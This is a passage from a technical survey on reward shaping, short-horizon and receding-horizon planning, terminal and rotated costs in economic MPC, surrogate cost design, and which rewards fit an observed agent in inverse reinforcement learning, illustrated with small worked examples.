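There are also planners for which shaping should make no difference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, study tasks where only success pays, and shape the rewards with a potential taken from the agent's own value estimates. Their planner already has a terminal value, which it learns from the shaped rewards. If it learned perfectly, that terminal value would be V* − Φ. Adding γ^h(V*(s_h) − Φ(s_h)) to the leftover γ^h Φ(s_h) gives γ^h V*(s_h), so the planner would rank its plans just as it would have without shaping. The gains that Li and colleagues report on more than 30 tasks therefore probably come from the learning process. Their own explanation points the same way: a reward model that sees almost nothing but zeros learns little, while the shaped reward gives it something to learn from at every step. (They also bias the value estimates towards rare successes, so shaping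 is not the only change.)

### The long-horizon reward that a short-horizon planner appears to pursue

The two-step planner at the fork goes left, and so would a far-sighted agent with some other reward. To find such a reward, start from the recursion for the planner's own values:

V^h(s) = max over a of E[R(s, a, s') + γV^(h−1)(s')]

In words, an h-step planner is a one-step planner with V^(h−1) as its terminal value, as Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, and Bertsekas both note. The recursion is not quite a Bellman equation, because it has V^h on the left and V^(h−1) on the right. The rest is elementary algebra. Add and subtract γV^h(s') inside the average:

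V^h(s) = max over a of E[R_h(s, a, s') + γV^h(s')], where R_h(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') − γ[V^h(s') − V^(h−1)(s')]

This is the Bellman equation for an agent with the reward R_h. V^h is its only solution, so V^h(s) is what a far-sighted agent with that reward can expect from state s. That agent's Q-function is Q^h, which the short-horizon planner also uses to choose actions. The two therefore act identically and have the same ties, so R_h is an equivalent long-horizon reward for the planner.

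The extra term charges the agent for entering a state. The charge is the discounted amount by which one more step of planning would raise the planner's estimate of that state's value. At the fork, these estimates are:

| | S | L | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V^1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| V^2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| V^3 | 8.1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

For h = 2, the estimates V^2 and V^1 differ only at R1, by 9, so the equivalent reward subtracts 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for entering R1 and leaves every other reward unchanged. For a far-sighted agent with this reward, going right is worth −8.1 + 8.1 = 0, so it goes left for the reward of 1. It behaves as if it were strongly averse to R1, but the planner it imitates has no such aversion and goes left because it cannot see what comes after R2.

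For h = 1, V^0 is zero everywhere, so the one-step planner acts like a far-sighted agent that is instead penalized 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering R2. At the fork, one step earlier, the discounted penalty is again 8.1, so the agent goes left as before. For h = 3, the estimates V^3 and V^2 differ only at S, which no step enters, so the equivalent reward is the original one.

The extra term is generally not potential-based. If it were, the 1999 theorem would guarantee that every short-horizon planner acts optimally. A potential-based reward adds the same discounted total, −Φ(S), to every endless path from S, but for h = 2 the extra term adds 0 to the left path and −8.1 to the right path.

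The general reason is that the agent pays on entering a state and gets nothing back on leaving it. Suppose some Φ satisfied

−γ[V^h(s') − V^(h−1)(s')] = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every pair of states. The left side does not depend on s, so Φ(s) would have to be the same for every s, and then V^h − V^(h−1) would have to be the same in every state too. In that special case V^(h−1) differs from V* only by a constant, and the planner already acts optimally.

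An extra reward term that is not potential-based may do no harm. In the example of the machine that is either worn or sound, with γ = ½ and an owner who plans two steps ahead, the equivalent reward subtracts 1 when a step ends with a worn machine and 0.25 when it ends with a sound one. No potential produces these penalties, yet the owner acts optimally. This is consistent with the necessity half of the theorem, which guarantees only that such a term leads to suboptimal behavior in some task.

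R_h is also not the only reward that fits. Adding any potential-based term to it gives another that fits equally well, because the agent with reward R_h is far-sighted and so the theorem applies. With V^h as the potential, the expected reward becomes Q^h(s, a) − V^h(s), which is zero for whatever the planner does and negative for anything else. At the fork with h = 2, this reward is 0 for going left and −1 for going right, and it does not mark R1 as a place to avoid. The 8.1 is therefore one way of describing the planner's behaviour, and an observer who sees only that behaviour has no reason to prefer it to the others.

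The same derivation works for a planner with a terminal value Φ if the recursion starts from V^0 = Φ instead of zero. If Φ = V*, every V^h equals V*, so the charges are zero and the planner's equivalent reward is its original reward. With Φ(L) = 20 and h = 9, looking one step further lowers the estimate for the dead end L from 20 × 0.9^8 to 20 × 0.9^9, so the charge for entering L is negative. The planner then acts like a far-sighted agent that receives a bonus of about 0.77 for every step that ends in L, and the discounted sum of these bonuses at the fork is about 7.75.

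### How much a truncated plan can lose

Few designers know V*, so it matters how much an inexact terminal value can cost. Let ε be the largest difference between Φ(s) and V*(s) in any state. For a one-step planner, *Plan Online, Learn Offline* quotes the classical bound:

loss ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)

At each step the planner may overrate a bad action's outcome by ε and underrate a good one's by ε, so it can lose up to 2γε. If it repeats the mistake at every later step, the discounted losses can add up to 2γε/(1 − γ). This bound is tight because some tasks and estimates produce exactly this loss. Sun and colleagues construct an example in which the estimates are close to the truth but rank the actions in the wrong order, so a greedy planner chooses the wrong action.

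Looking further ahead shrinks the error. Each planned step multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates V^(h−1) that an h-step planner relies on are within γ^(h−1)ε of the truth. Since this planner is a one-step planner with V^(h−1) as its terminal value, the one-step bound gives

loss ≤ 2γ^h ε/(1 − γ)

Chang (2022), in *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, reports the same rate of decline, proportional to γ^h. He still calls the choice of terminal value critical, because the initial error can be as large as a constant divided by 1 − γ, which is large when the agent gives distant rewards a lot of weight. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives a practical version of the argument for a controller that uses a neural network as its terminal cost. The steps planned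 before the terminal cost reduce the effect of the network's inaccuracies.

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* states a sharper bound, 2γ^h ε/(1 − γ^h), but its proof assumes the agent carries out all h steps of each plan. A receding-horizon controller carries out one step and replans, and it can lose more than this bound, as another invented example shows. An agent can wait where it is, for a reward of −1.6, or walk into a first room. From there it moves to a second room and stays. Every action except waiting has a reward of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and all the true values are 0. The terminal value is 1 for the first room, −1 for the second and 0 for the place where the agent waits, so ε is 1.

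With h = 2, a plan to walk in at once ends in the second room and scores 0.81 × (−1) = −0.81. A plan to wait once and then walk in ends in the first room and scores −1.6 + 0.81 = −0.79. Waiting twice scores −3.04. The second plan scores highest, so the planner waits. The comparison is the same at every step, so it never walks in. Its discounted loss is 1.6/(1 − 0.9) = 16. The sharper bound is about 8.5, and the bound for replanning is 16.2. An agent that carried out its first plan in full would have lost 1.6.

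Sun and colleagues prove a bound of the same sharper form, but for a single fixed policy that does best over the next k steps from every state. The waiting agent isn't following such a policy, because it plans to wait now and walk in later from the same spot.

These bounds are worst cases, often much larger than the actual loss. At the fork with no terminal value, ε is 10, the value of R2, and the bound for replanning is 200 × 0.9^h. It drops below 7.1, the loss from going left, only at h = 32, though planning three steps ahead is enough to avoid that loss. The bound also doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed across states. For example, adding the same constant to every state's terminal value, including that of the finished task (treated as a state the agent never leaves), increases ε without changing any decision.

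*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends the analysis to planners whose model is also inexact, and *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates the result. In this version, the factor γ^h applies to the error in the terminal value. Model errors and any failure to find the best plan enter through separate terms, so a longer horizon does not remove them. The denominator is again 1 − γ^h, so the same caution about replanning applies.

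### Lowering the discount instead of cutting the plan

A designer can also shorten an agent's view gradually by making it discount the future more steeply. According to Sun and colleagues, Ng showed in his 2003 dissertation that shaping with a potential close to V* allows a lower discount factor with little loss in performance.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turn the idea into a training method. The designer supplies a guess Φ at the value of each state, which they call a heuristic, and picks a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The agent then solves a modified problem with

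reward R(s, a, s') + (1 − λ)γΦ(s') and discount factor λγ

With λ = 1, this is the original problem. With λ = 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and uses Φ as its terminal value. For λ between 0 and 1, it splits the weight γ that it would normally give to the next state's value, giving a share 1 − λ to the heuristic Φ and a share λ to the rewards it expects to collect. Cheng and colleagues show that, up to a further potential-based term, this is the same as shaping the reward with Φ and then lowering the discount factor from γ to λγ.

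At the fork, an agent with Φ = 0 values going right at 10 × (0.9λ)² and goes right when λ exceeds about 0.35. With Φ = V*, it goes right for every λ. With the harmful potential, Φ(L) = 20, going left is worth 1 + 18(1 − λ)/(1 − 0.9λ), and the agent goes left unless λ exceeds about 0.95. Raising λ in the smooth version therefore has much the same effect as lengthening the horizon in the truncated one.

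Cheng and colleagues split the agent's total loss into two parts. One part, the regret, comes from solving the modified problem imperfectly, and tends to be smaller when λ is low, because a short-horizon problem takes less experience to learn. The other, the bias, comes from relying on Φ in place of the true values. It is zero when λ = 1 or when Φ = V*. If Φ is within ε of V* after the best constant shift, the bias is at most

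(1 − λγ)²ε/(1 − γ)²

This bound shows the direction of the trade-off better than its size. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0, it allows a loss of 100ε, while the one-step bound allows 18ε. With λ = 1, it still allows a loss of ε, although the bias is then zero.

A heuristic can be useful even if its values are far too low. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states in which the best policy always moves right. Halving the discount factor with no heuristic makes the agent short-sighted. The value function of that short-sighted policy makes a bad heuristic, and with λ = 0.5 the agent still doesn't find the best policy. It does find it when the heuristic is the value function of a random policy, although the random policy earns even less from the starting state. The random policy's values rise and fall along the chain in the same way as V*, which matters more for choosing a direction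 than their size.

Tests of the method on simulated robots used 30 runs per condition. On a reaching task that gave no useful reward before the goal, the standard learner struggled with or without potential-based shaping, while the heuristic-guided version learned much faster. The heuristic-guided version also generally learned faster on four tasks with frequent rewards, though the gain was small on one and it may have settled on a worse solution on another. Shaping alone made the standard learner perform worse than it did without shaping.

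Cheng and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that shaping changes the scale of the rewards, to which the learner is sensitive. The second is that shaping leaves the discount factor unchanged, so an agent given V* as a potential still tries to work out the distant consequences of each action, even though it could act on the next reward alone. A further test on a hopping robot supports the second explanation. Performance was best with λ near 0.95 and fell when they raised it above 0.98, closer to the original problem. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they tuned its λ schedule separately for each task and each heuristic, in addition to the settings it shared with the standard learner.

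## Engineered controllers: terminal costs and cost functions that differ from the task

Engineers who design receding-horizon controllers often care more about stability than about lost reward. A stable controller brings a system to its target and keeps it there. Planning over a short horizon can fail to achieve this at all. Grüne and Zanon (2024), in *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, give a simple example in which a state x should stay at 0. At each step the controller applies a push u, and the state becomes 2x + u, so any deviation doubles unless the controller acts. Each step costs u², with no discounting. Applying no push has zero cost, so it is the best plan at every horizon, and any deviation from 0 grows without bound.

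Grüne and Zanon show that adding a terminal cost of ax² at the last planned state stabilises the system for any positive a, given a long enough horizon. The example can be solved exactly. At each step the controller multiplies x by the factor in the table, and the deviation shrinks if the factor is below 1.

| Terminal cost | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
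| 0.1x² | 1.82 | 1.47 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 3x² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This terminal cost adds something the engineer wants, a system that stays put, which the step costs leave out. It is not an estimate of the costs beyond the horizon, because a far-sighted agent that minimises u² also does nothing, so its future costs are zero from every state. The 1999 theorem doesn't rule out such an addition, because it requires a bounded potential and either discounting or a final state that ends the task. Here the leftover term ax² quadruples with every step in which the controller does nothing. If an engineer shaped a far-sighted agent's costs with this potential, that agent would start pushing too.

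The standard way to prove stability uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state that falls along every controlled path until the system reaches its target. Write f(x, u) for the next state, l(x, u) for the stage cost (the cost of one step) and V_f for the terminal cost. The engineer chooses V_f so that in every state x some action u satisfies

V_f(f(x, u)) ≤ V_f(x) − l(x, u)

so the terminal cost falls by at least the cost of the step. Suppose the controller has found its best h-step plan, with total cost J, and takes the first step. It could now keep the remaining h − 1 steps and append one more, using the action that the inequality promises. The appended step and the new terminal cost together are no more than the old terminal cost, so this plan costs at most J minus the cost of the step just taken. The best new plan can only be cheaper. The total planned cost therefore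 falls at every step, and if the stage cost is positive everywhere except at the target, it can only stop falling there. The planned cost is itself a Lyapunov function.

For ax² in the example, the inequality holds when a is 3 or more. If a is smaller, the horizon has to be longer to compensate. V* satisfies the inequality with equality, which is the Bellman equation, but the engineer doesn't need V*. If V_f is never negative, adding up the inequality along a path shows that V_f(x) is at least the cost of getting from x to the target. The terminal cost can therefore be an overestimate, which is easier to find than the exact value.

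It is still hard to find such a function for every state. *A generalized approach to Economic Model Predictive Control with terminal penalty functions* describes the usual method, which Mayne and colleagues set out in 2000. It combines a terminal cost, a constraint that the plan must end in some region around the target, and a simple local controller that works inside that region. The inequality then only has to hold in that region.

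### The rotated cost of economic MPC

The proof needs a stage cost that is lowest at the target. Engineers who track a set temperature or position can choose such a cost, but a company that runs a plant for profit may have a quite different one. In economic MPC the controller minimises that cost directly. Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings (2012) point out in *On average performance and stability of economic model predictive control* that an economic cost need not be lowest at its best equilibrium.

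A hypothetical shop starts each day either stocked or empty. Trading normally earns 2 and keeps it stocked. A clearance sale earns 5 and leaves it empty. Restocking an empty shop costs 2, and leaving it empty costs nothing. The best long-run plan is to trade normally, which earns 2 a day, while alternating between sales and restocking earns an average of 1.5. But the sale has the lowest single-step cost, −5, so an owner who plans one day ahead holds the sale and then leaves the shop empty for good.

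Diehl, Amrit and Rawlings (2011), in *A Lyapunov Function for Economic Optimizing Model Predictive Control*, dealt with such costs by analysing a different cost that leads to the same plans. Engineers call it the rotated cost:

L(x, u) = l(x, u) + λ(x) − λ(f(x, u))

One usually also subtracts the cost of the best steady state, so that L is zero there. The function λ assigns a number to each state. In the first version, as Zanon, Gruene and Diehl (2015) recount, λ came from Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the optimal cost changes when a constraint is relaxed slightly. Angeli and colleagues allowed more general functions, called storage functions after Jan Willems's work of the early 1970s on systems that store and dissipate energy. If some λ makes L positive everywhere away from the best steady state, the system is strictly dissipative.

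For the shop, let λ be 0 when stocked and −3.5 when empty:

| Step | Cost l | Cost relative to the steady state | λ(x) − λ(f(x, u)) | Rotated cost L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trade normally | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| clearance sale | −5 | −3 | +3.5 | 0.5 |
| restock | 2 | 4 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| leave empty | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Trading normally is now the cheapest step. Any λ(empty) between −4 and −3 would work. The −4 end corresponds to how far an empty shop falls behind a stocked one, because its owner pays 2 to restock and misses a day's profit of 2.

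This is potential-based shaping with the signs reversed. Adding λ(x) − λ(x') to a cost is the same as adding λ(x') − λ(x) to a reward, so λ plays the role of Φ and γ is 1. The two literatures differ on how to handle the end of the plan.

| | Potential-based shaping | Rotated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the reward of a step | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | λ(x') − λ(x), and a constant |
| Left over after h steps | γ^h Φ(s_h) − Φ(s_0) | λ(x_h) − λ(x_0), and h times the constant |
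| Change to the terminal cost | none | add λ |
| Effect on an h-step plan | Φ acts as a terminal value | none |
| Usual purpose | faster learning | a proof of stability |

Grüne and Zanon prove that rotating the stage costs leaves the plan unchanged at every finite horizon if the terminal cost also changes from V_f to V_f + λ. The added λ(x_h) cancels the −λ(x_h) left by the rotated stage costs, and what remains depends only on the current state and the number of steps. In the shop, the one-day owner with rotated costs and λ as the terminal cost compares 0 for trading with 0.5 − 3.5 = −3 for the sale, so he still holds the sale, by the same margin as before. With the rotated costs but no terminal cost, he would compare 0 with 0.5 and keep trading. When a designer shapes a short-horizon planner, she likewise leaves the terminal cost alone, and this changes the plan.

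Engineers want the plan to stay the same because they normally run the original controller and use the rotated problem only to show that this controller is stable. Both problems have the same plans, but the rotated costs are never negative, so their planned total can serve as a Lyapunov function. Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller present the simplest form of Angeli and colleagues' theorem in *Economic Model Predictive Control*. In that form, every plan must end exactly at the best steady state, so λ(x_h) is the same for every plan and the terminal cost doesn't need to change.

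Although the original and rotated problems give the same plans, *A Gauss-Newton-Like Hessian Approximation for Economic NMPC* (2020) notes that their Lagrange multipliers differ, which people often neglect. Finding the storage function λ can be difficult, and *Verification of Dissipativity and Evaluation of Storage Function in Economic Nonlinear MPC* (2021) uses Q-learning to look for one.

An engineer who knows the storage function λ can also use it to choose a terminal cost. In the system that doubles its deviations, −x² works as a storage function. The rotated cost is then 2(u + x)² + x², which is positive unless both x and u are zero. But without a terminal cost in the original problem, the equivalent rotated problem has a terminal cost of −x², which rewards the controller for letting x grow. Grüne and Zanon show that, under some technical conditions and with a long enough horizon, the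 system settles near its equilibrium if the rotated terminal cost, V_f + λ, has a lower bound. For exact convergence, they require V_f + λ to be zero at the equilibrium and nowhere negative, along with a stronger condition on the planned costs. They tested this on a nonlinear version of the system, which was unstable without a terminal cost. A rough quadratic terminal cost brought it close to equilibrium, and closer with a horizon of 5 than with 3. With a terminal cost matched to λ, it converged with a horizon of 3, up to rounding errors.

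### Correcting the cost when the model is wrong

So far the planner has known exactly what its actions do. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a planner with a wrong model can still act optimally if someone changes its stage cost and terminal cost. Their result is easiest to follow with rewards. Give the planner V* as its terminal value, and replace the reward for taking action a in state s by

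Q*(s, a) − γ × (the average V* of the next state, according to the model)

Q* and V* belong to the real system. Over a plan through the predicted states s_0, s_1, …, s_h, each −γV* term combines with the Q* of the following step, and the last one cancels the terminal value. The total is

Q*(s_0, a_0) + γ[Q*(s_1, a_1) − V*(s_1)] + … + γ^(h−1)[Q*(s_(h−1), a_(h−1)) − V*(s_(h−1))]

The brackets are advantages, so they are never positive, and each is zero if the planned action is the best one in its predicted state. The planner therefore maximizes its objective by starting with the action that has the highest Q*. Its predictions of later states may be completely wrong, but its first action is optimal, and it replans from the state it actually reaches.

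Suppose the owner of the machine from the first section believes that servicing has no effect on a worn machine. V* is 4 when the machine is worn and 8 when it is sound, and γ is ½. Even with V* as his terminal value, he scores servicing at 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 and running at 1 + ½ × 4 = 3, so he never services the machine. The modified reward for servicing is 4 − ½ × 4 = 2 instead of 0. Servicing now scores 2 + ½ × 4 = 4, its true Q-value, and he acts optimally. The extra 2 is the discounted value of the improvement his model fails to predict. An observer who found this reward in the controller might well conclude that the owner values servicing for its own sake.

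The formula is little use for designing a controller, because computing it requires Q*, and anyone who knew Q* could act on it directly. Gros and Zanon acknowledge this, and add that in most non-trivial cases no setting of a practical controller's parameters reproduces the modified cost exactly. They propose adjusting the parameters by reinforcement learning instead, and accept an approximate result. McKinnon and Schoellig, in *Context-aware Cost Shaping to Reduce the Impact of Model Error*, take a more direct approach for a robot that repeats the same path: they correct the cost its model predicts, which discourages actions that turn out to cost more than predicted.

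Gros and Zanon extend the rotated cost to discounted problems, where it has the same form as discounted potential-based shaping. They also let λ depend on the action, as long as it is lowest for the optimal action in each state. Checking that condition requires knowing the optimal policy, but a λ that depends only on the state always satisfies it. The 1999 theorem similarly separates shaping rewards that are safe in any task from those that are safe only for a designer who knows the task.

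When a controller's cost is learned from data, matching the optimal value function is no evidence that the policy is optimal, because a suitable λ can make the value function match any bounded target without changing what the controller does. The Q-function has to match too, since it also covers the actions that the controller doesn't take.

### A car that changes lane under the wrong cost

In *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (2021), Jain, Chan, Brown and Dragan search empirically for a cost function that makes a planner drive a simulated car well. They let the planner drive with a candidate cost, called a surrogate, and score the resulting drive under a true cost that describes good driving. A search algorithm called CMA-ES generates many candidates, keeps the better ones and looks for improvements near them. It needs only the scores, not knowledge of how the planner works.

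In one scenario, a car that plans five steps ahead is behind a slower car. Changing lanes would take it close to the lane line for some time, which the true cost penalises, and most of the gain in speed would come after the five steps. When it plans with the true cost, the car therefore slows down and stays in its lane, like the two-step planner at the fork that takes the reward of 1. When it plans with the surrogate, it changes lanes, and the true cost of the whole drive is lower.

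Two other scenarios concern different weaknesses of the planner. It improves a single initial plan by small changes, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves. In one scenario, a car has to move into the right lane but has another car to its right. With the true cost, the planner never finds the plan of slowing down and merging behind the other car. With a surrogate cost, the car merges without the planner needing any extra starting plans.

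The last scenario is about replanning. A slow car ahead straddles two lanes and is equally likely to move into either. The best response is to keep going and take whichever lane becomes free. But the planner looks for one fixed sequence of actions to cover both possibilities, ignoring that it can replan after seeing what the other car does, so it slows down and picks a lane arbitrarily. Under the surrogate, it keeps its speed and doesn't choose until the other car has shown which lane it will take.

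They then repeated all three scenarios with a simulated wind that the planner's model left out. New searches found surrogates that again beat the true cost, and the car drove about as well as it had without wind.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis had studied the general form of this question as the optimal reward problem. A designer has a reward R and an agent with limited abilities. She may give the agent any reward r from some set, and wants the one for which the agent's behaviour earns the most R:

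r* = the r that maximises the expected return, measured by R, of an agent that plans with r

No choice of r beats R for an agent that plans perfectly, but a limited agent can do strictly better with another r that compensates for its particular mistakes. The driving surrogate is one answer to the problem of choosing r, expressed as a cost.

The surrogate is very unlikely to be potential-based, and nothing in the search requires it to be. For example, changing how much a cost function penalises closeness to the lane line adds a penalty that depends on the car's position. The worked example showed that a penalty for entering a state is potential-based only if it is the same for every state. The 1999 theorem therefore does not guarantee that a far-sighted planner would drive well with the surrogate.

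The fork shows how a bonus tuned for one horizon can fail at a longer one. Add a road that leads from R1 back to S with no reward, and suppose the designer finds that a bonus of 2 for entering R1 fixes the two-step planner. At S the planner now compares 2 on the right with 1 on the left, so it goes right. At R1 it compares 9 for going on with 1.8 for going back and collecting the bonus again, so it goes on to the 10. Suppose a faster computer then lets the planner look four steps ahead. From R1, going straight on is still worth 9, but going back, collecting the bonus and then heading for the 10 is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.9³ × 10 = 9.09. The planner therefore turns back every time it reaches R1 and never gets to the 10, although a four-step planner with the original reward would have gone straight there. Potential-based shaping with Φ = V* would have added a reward of −1.71 for stepping back, and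 it works at every horizon.

So a surrogate is specific to the planner it was made for, and an engineer who improves the planner may have to search for a new one. In return, a surrogate can also correct mistakes in the middle of a plan, while a potential-based term can only act as a terminal cost, which corrects the end. An exact terminal cost would remove the short-horizon problem, as V* did at the fork, provided the planner found the best plan. But as Jain and colleagues point out, planners also get stuck at local optima and fail to account for replanning. In the replanning scenario, the mistake is in the middle of the plan, where the planner doesn't account for its own later choices.

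### Learning the correction from longer plans

Searching by trial and error becomes slow when the cost function has many parameters. If the main weakness is a short horizon, a slower planner with a longer horizon can provide a target for the short plans. Tamar and colleagues used this approach in *Learning from the Hindsight Plan* (2016) for robots that repeat a task. Between attempts, there is time to compute a longer-horizon "hindsight plan". Their method then reshapes the cost so that short-horizon planning in the next attempt comes closer to that plan. They tested it on manipulation tasks, including peg insertion with a real robot.

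*ZipMPC* (Rickenbach, Lahoud and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for racing cars, but its correction depends on the track. Each time the car plans, a neural network takes the car's state and the curvature of the track ahead, over the long-horizon planner's full horizon, and outputs an adjustment to the cost of each step in the short plan. In training, both planners start from the same randomly chosen states, and the network learns to reduce the difference between the first few steps of their plans. This requires calculating how slight changes in the costs would change the short plan, which the method does by differentiating through the planner's optimisation.

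Lap times in simulation, in seconds, show how much of the gap this closes:

| Car model and track | Short / long horizon | Short planner | ZipMPC | Long planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple, training track | 5 / 25 | 9.10 | 8.39 | 8.29 |
| detailed, training track | 12 / 45 | 20.36 | 12.82 | 9.89 |
| detailed, training track | 6 / 45 | no lap completed | 12.82 | 9.89 |
| detailed, first new track | 12 / 45 | 15.12 | 12.00 | 8.72 |
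| detailed, second new track | 12 / 45 | 17.74 | 15.12 | 10.25 |

With the simple car model, ZipMPC drives almost as fast as the long-horizon planner. With the detailed model it is still much slower, especially on the second new track, but it needs 77% less computing time per step than the planner with a horizon of 12 and 88% less with a horizon of 6. With the six-step horizon it finished at least 80% of its laps, but not all of them. Rickenbach and colleagues also ran ZipMPC on miniature cars without retraining, and the car again used the information about the track ahead. They do not claim that ZipMPC inherits the long-horizon planner's stability guarantees, since it only approximates that planner.

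For comparison, they trained a network to output the long-horizon planner's actions directly, without doing any planning. With the simple car model and horizons of 5 for the short planner and 25 for the long one, the network's imitation error was 0.086, much closer to ZipMPC's 0.068 than to the short planner's 0.203. Yet the network never completed a lap, while the short planner did, probably because the short planner, like ZipMPC, checks each plan against a model of the car and the track limits.

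The learned costs would look odd to someone trying to infer the car's task from them. One term rewards the car for being to one side of the track's centre line, and its sign changes between left and right bends. This term gives the planner information about bends beyond its short horizon. The costs also depend on the state from which the car is planning, so the same predicted position can have a different cost a moment later. They therefore don't define a fixed reward function R(s, a, s') that could be given to a far-sighted agent or tested for a potential.

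SLOPE, the 2026 method of Li and colleagues for tasks that reward only success, stays with potential-based shaping. It builds on a planner that samples many sequences of actions, keeps those with the highest predicted returns and samples again around their average. When success lies beyond the horizon and the value estimates are still flat, all the returns are close to zero. The planner is then averaging a random selection of its own noise. SLOPE gives it differences to work with by using the potential

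Φ(s) = η × max over a of Q(s, a)

where Q is a slowly updated copy of the agent's own estimates and η is a scaling factor. The method's bias towards rare successes comes from giving more weight to errors where the estimate is too low, which keeps Q high in states that have occasionally led to success.

Li and colleagues report that SLOPE consistently outperformed the leading alternatives on five sets of benchmark tasks, including some with frequent rewards. They combined it with two different model-based learners and also tried it on real robots. The potential changes as the agent learns, but they treat it as fixed during each phase of planning and training, and claim policy invariance only within a phase. Even an over-optimistic Q then doesn't change which policy is optimal for a far-sighted planner, but it can still cause a planner that looks only a few steps ahead to choose badly, as the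 potential of 20 on the dead end did at the fork.

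## Observing a far-sighted agent: which rewards fit its behaviour

An observer sees how an agent acts and tries to infer its reward, which reverses the designer's problem of predicting how an agent will act on a given reward. Suppose the observer works under ideal conditions, with unlimited data, exact knowledge of what each action does, and an agent that takes the whole future into account with a discount factor she knows.

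The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell lets designers add a potential-based reward without changing which behaviour is optimal. The observer, who sees only behaviour, can therefore never rule out such an addition. When she watches the owner of the machine that is either worn or sound (with γ = ½, as before), she cannot tell whether he services it for the income that follows or because he likes servicing it and tolerates running it.

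There may be many more reward changes she cannot detect than the theorem covers, because it includes only those that are undetectable in every environment, and she watches just one.

### An agent that never makes a mistake

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly which rewards fit an optimal agent. Suppose the observer knows every optimal action in every state. A reward R' fits if and only if there is some function Ψ that assigns a number to each state such that

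E[R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the optimal actions and for no others. Ψ is the value function that the agent would have under R'. The observer may choose any Ψ she likes, and then make each wrong action fall short by any amount she likes.

With Ψ = 0, for example, servicing a worn machine and running a sound one must both earn 0, and the other two actions must earn something negative. One reward that fits gives −0.001 for running a worn machine and −1,000 for servicing a sound one. Every reward that fits has the same optimal policy for this machine, so any of them will do if she only wants to compute that policy. But the choice matters if she uses a learning algorithm that stops short of the optimum, as they often do. An owner who starts with a worn machine and always runs it falls only 0.002 short of the optimal return under this reward, but under the original rewards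 he falls 2 short of the optimal 4.

An observer usually doesn't know the optimal action in every state, because an optimal agent visits only some of them. In the worked example, the agent always goes right at the fork, so the observer never sees it in the dead end L. Even if she knew all the other rewards, she could conclude only that staying in L earns less than about 0.79 per step, since anything more would make the left branch better.

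### An agent whose mistakes depend on their cost

An agent that sometimes takes the wrong action is more informative, as long as it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The standard model is an entropy-regularised agent. Write f(s, a) for the expected reward of taking action a in state s. The agent maximises the discounted sum of

f(s, a) + λ × (the entropy of its policy in state s)

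Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices, and λ sets how much it values doing so. The best policy for this objective is

π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ]

where Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s')] and V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), with the sum taken over the actions. This is the Boltzmann rule again, except that the Q-values include future entropy bonuses.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

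f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy contains no information about V. If any function v replaces V, the resulting reward still produces the observed policy. Adding γE[v(s')] to both sides gives the Q-value, λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Since the probabilities in each state sum to 1, λ log Σ exp(Q/λ) equals v(s). So v is the value function for this reward, and the best policy is π.

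Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n degrees of freedom, one for each state.

The term v(s) − γE[v(s')] is a potential-based shaping reward with Φ = −v, averaged over the next state. For an entropy-regularised agent in a single environment, potentials therefore account for all the ambiguity in f. For an optimal agent they account for only part of it. (The observer also has to know λ, because doubling both λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged.)

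Suppose the machine's owner is entropy-regularised with λ = 1 and has the original rewards. He services a worn machine 71% of the time and runs a sound one 98.4% of the time. Three choices of v give three rewards that fit this behaviour perfectly:

| Action | Probability | v(worn) = 4.47, v(sound) = 8.25 | v = 0 in both states | v(worn) = 0, v(sound) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run when worn | 0.291 | 1 | −1.23 | −1.23 |
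| service when worn | 0.709 | 0 | −0.34 | −5.34 |
| run when sound | 0.984 | 6 | −0.02 | 9.98 |
| service when sound | 0.016 | 0 | −4.13 | 0.87 |

The first v is the owner's true value function, so it recovers the original rewards. In the last column, he dislikes servicing a worn machine and does it only because a sound one brings such high rewards. With v = 0, each reward is the logarithm of the action's probability. All states are then worth the same, so he has no reason to prefer an action for the state it leads to, and he services the worn machine because he prefers servicing it to running it.

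Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such rewards myopic. They show that inferring a myopic reward from demonstrations is equivalent to fitting the policy directly, so the observer learns only how to copy the agent. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator. In one common model, the probability of a path is proportional to the probability of its transitions multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. Fitting this model amounts to setting the value function to a constant.

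### Rewards that depend on the outcome

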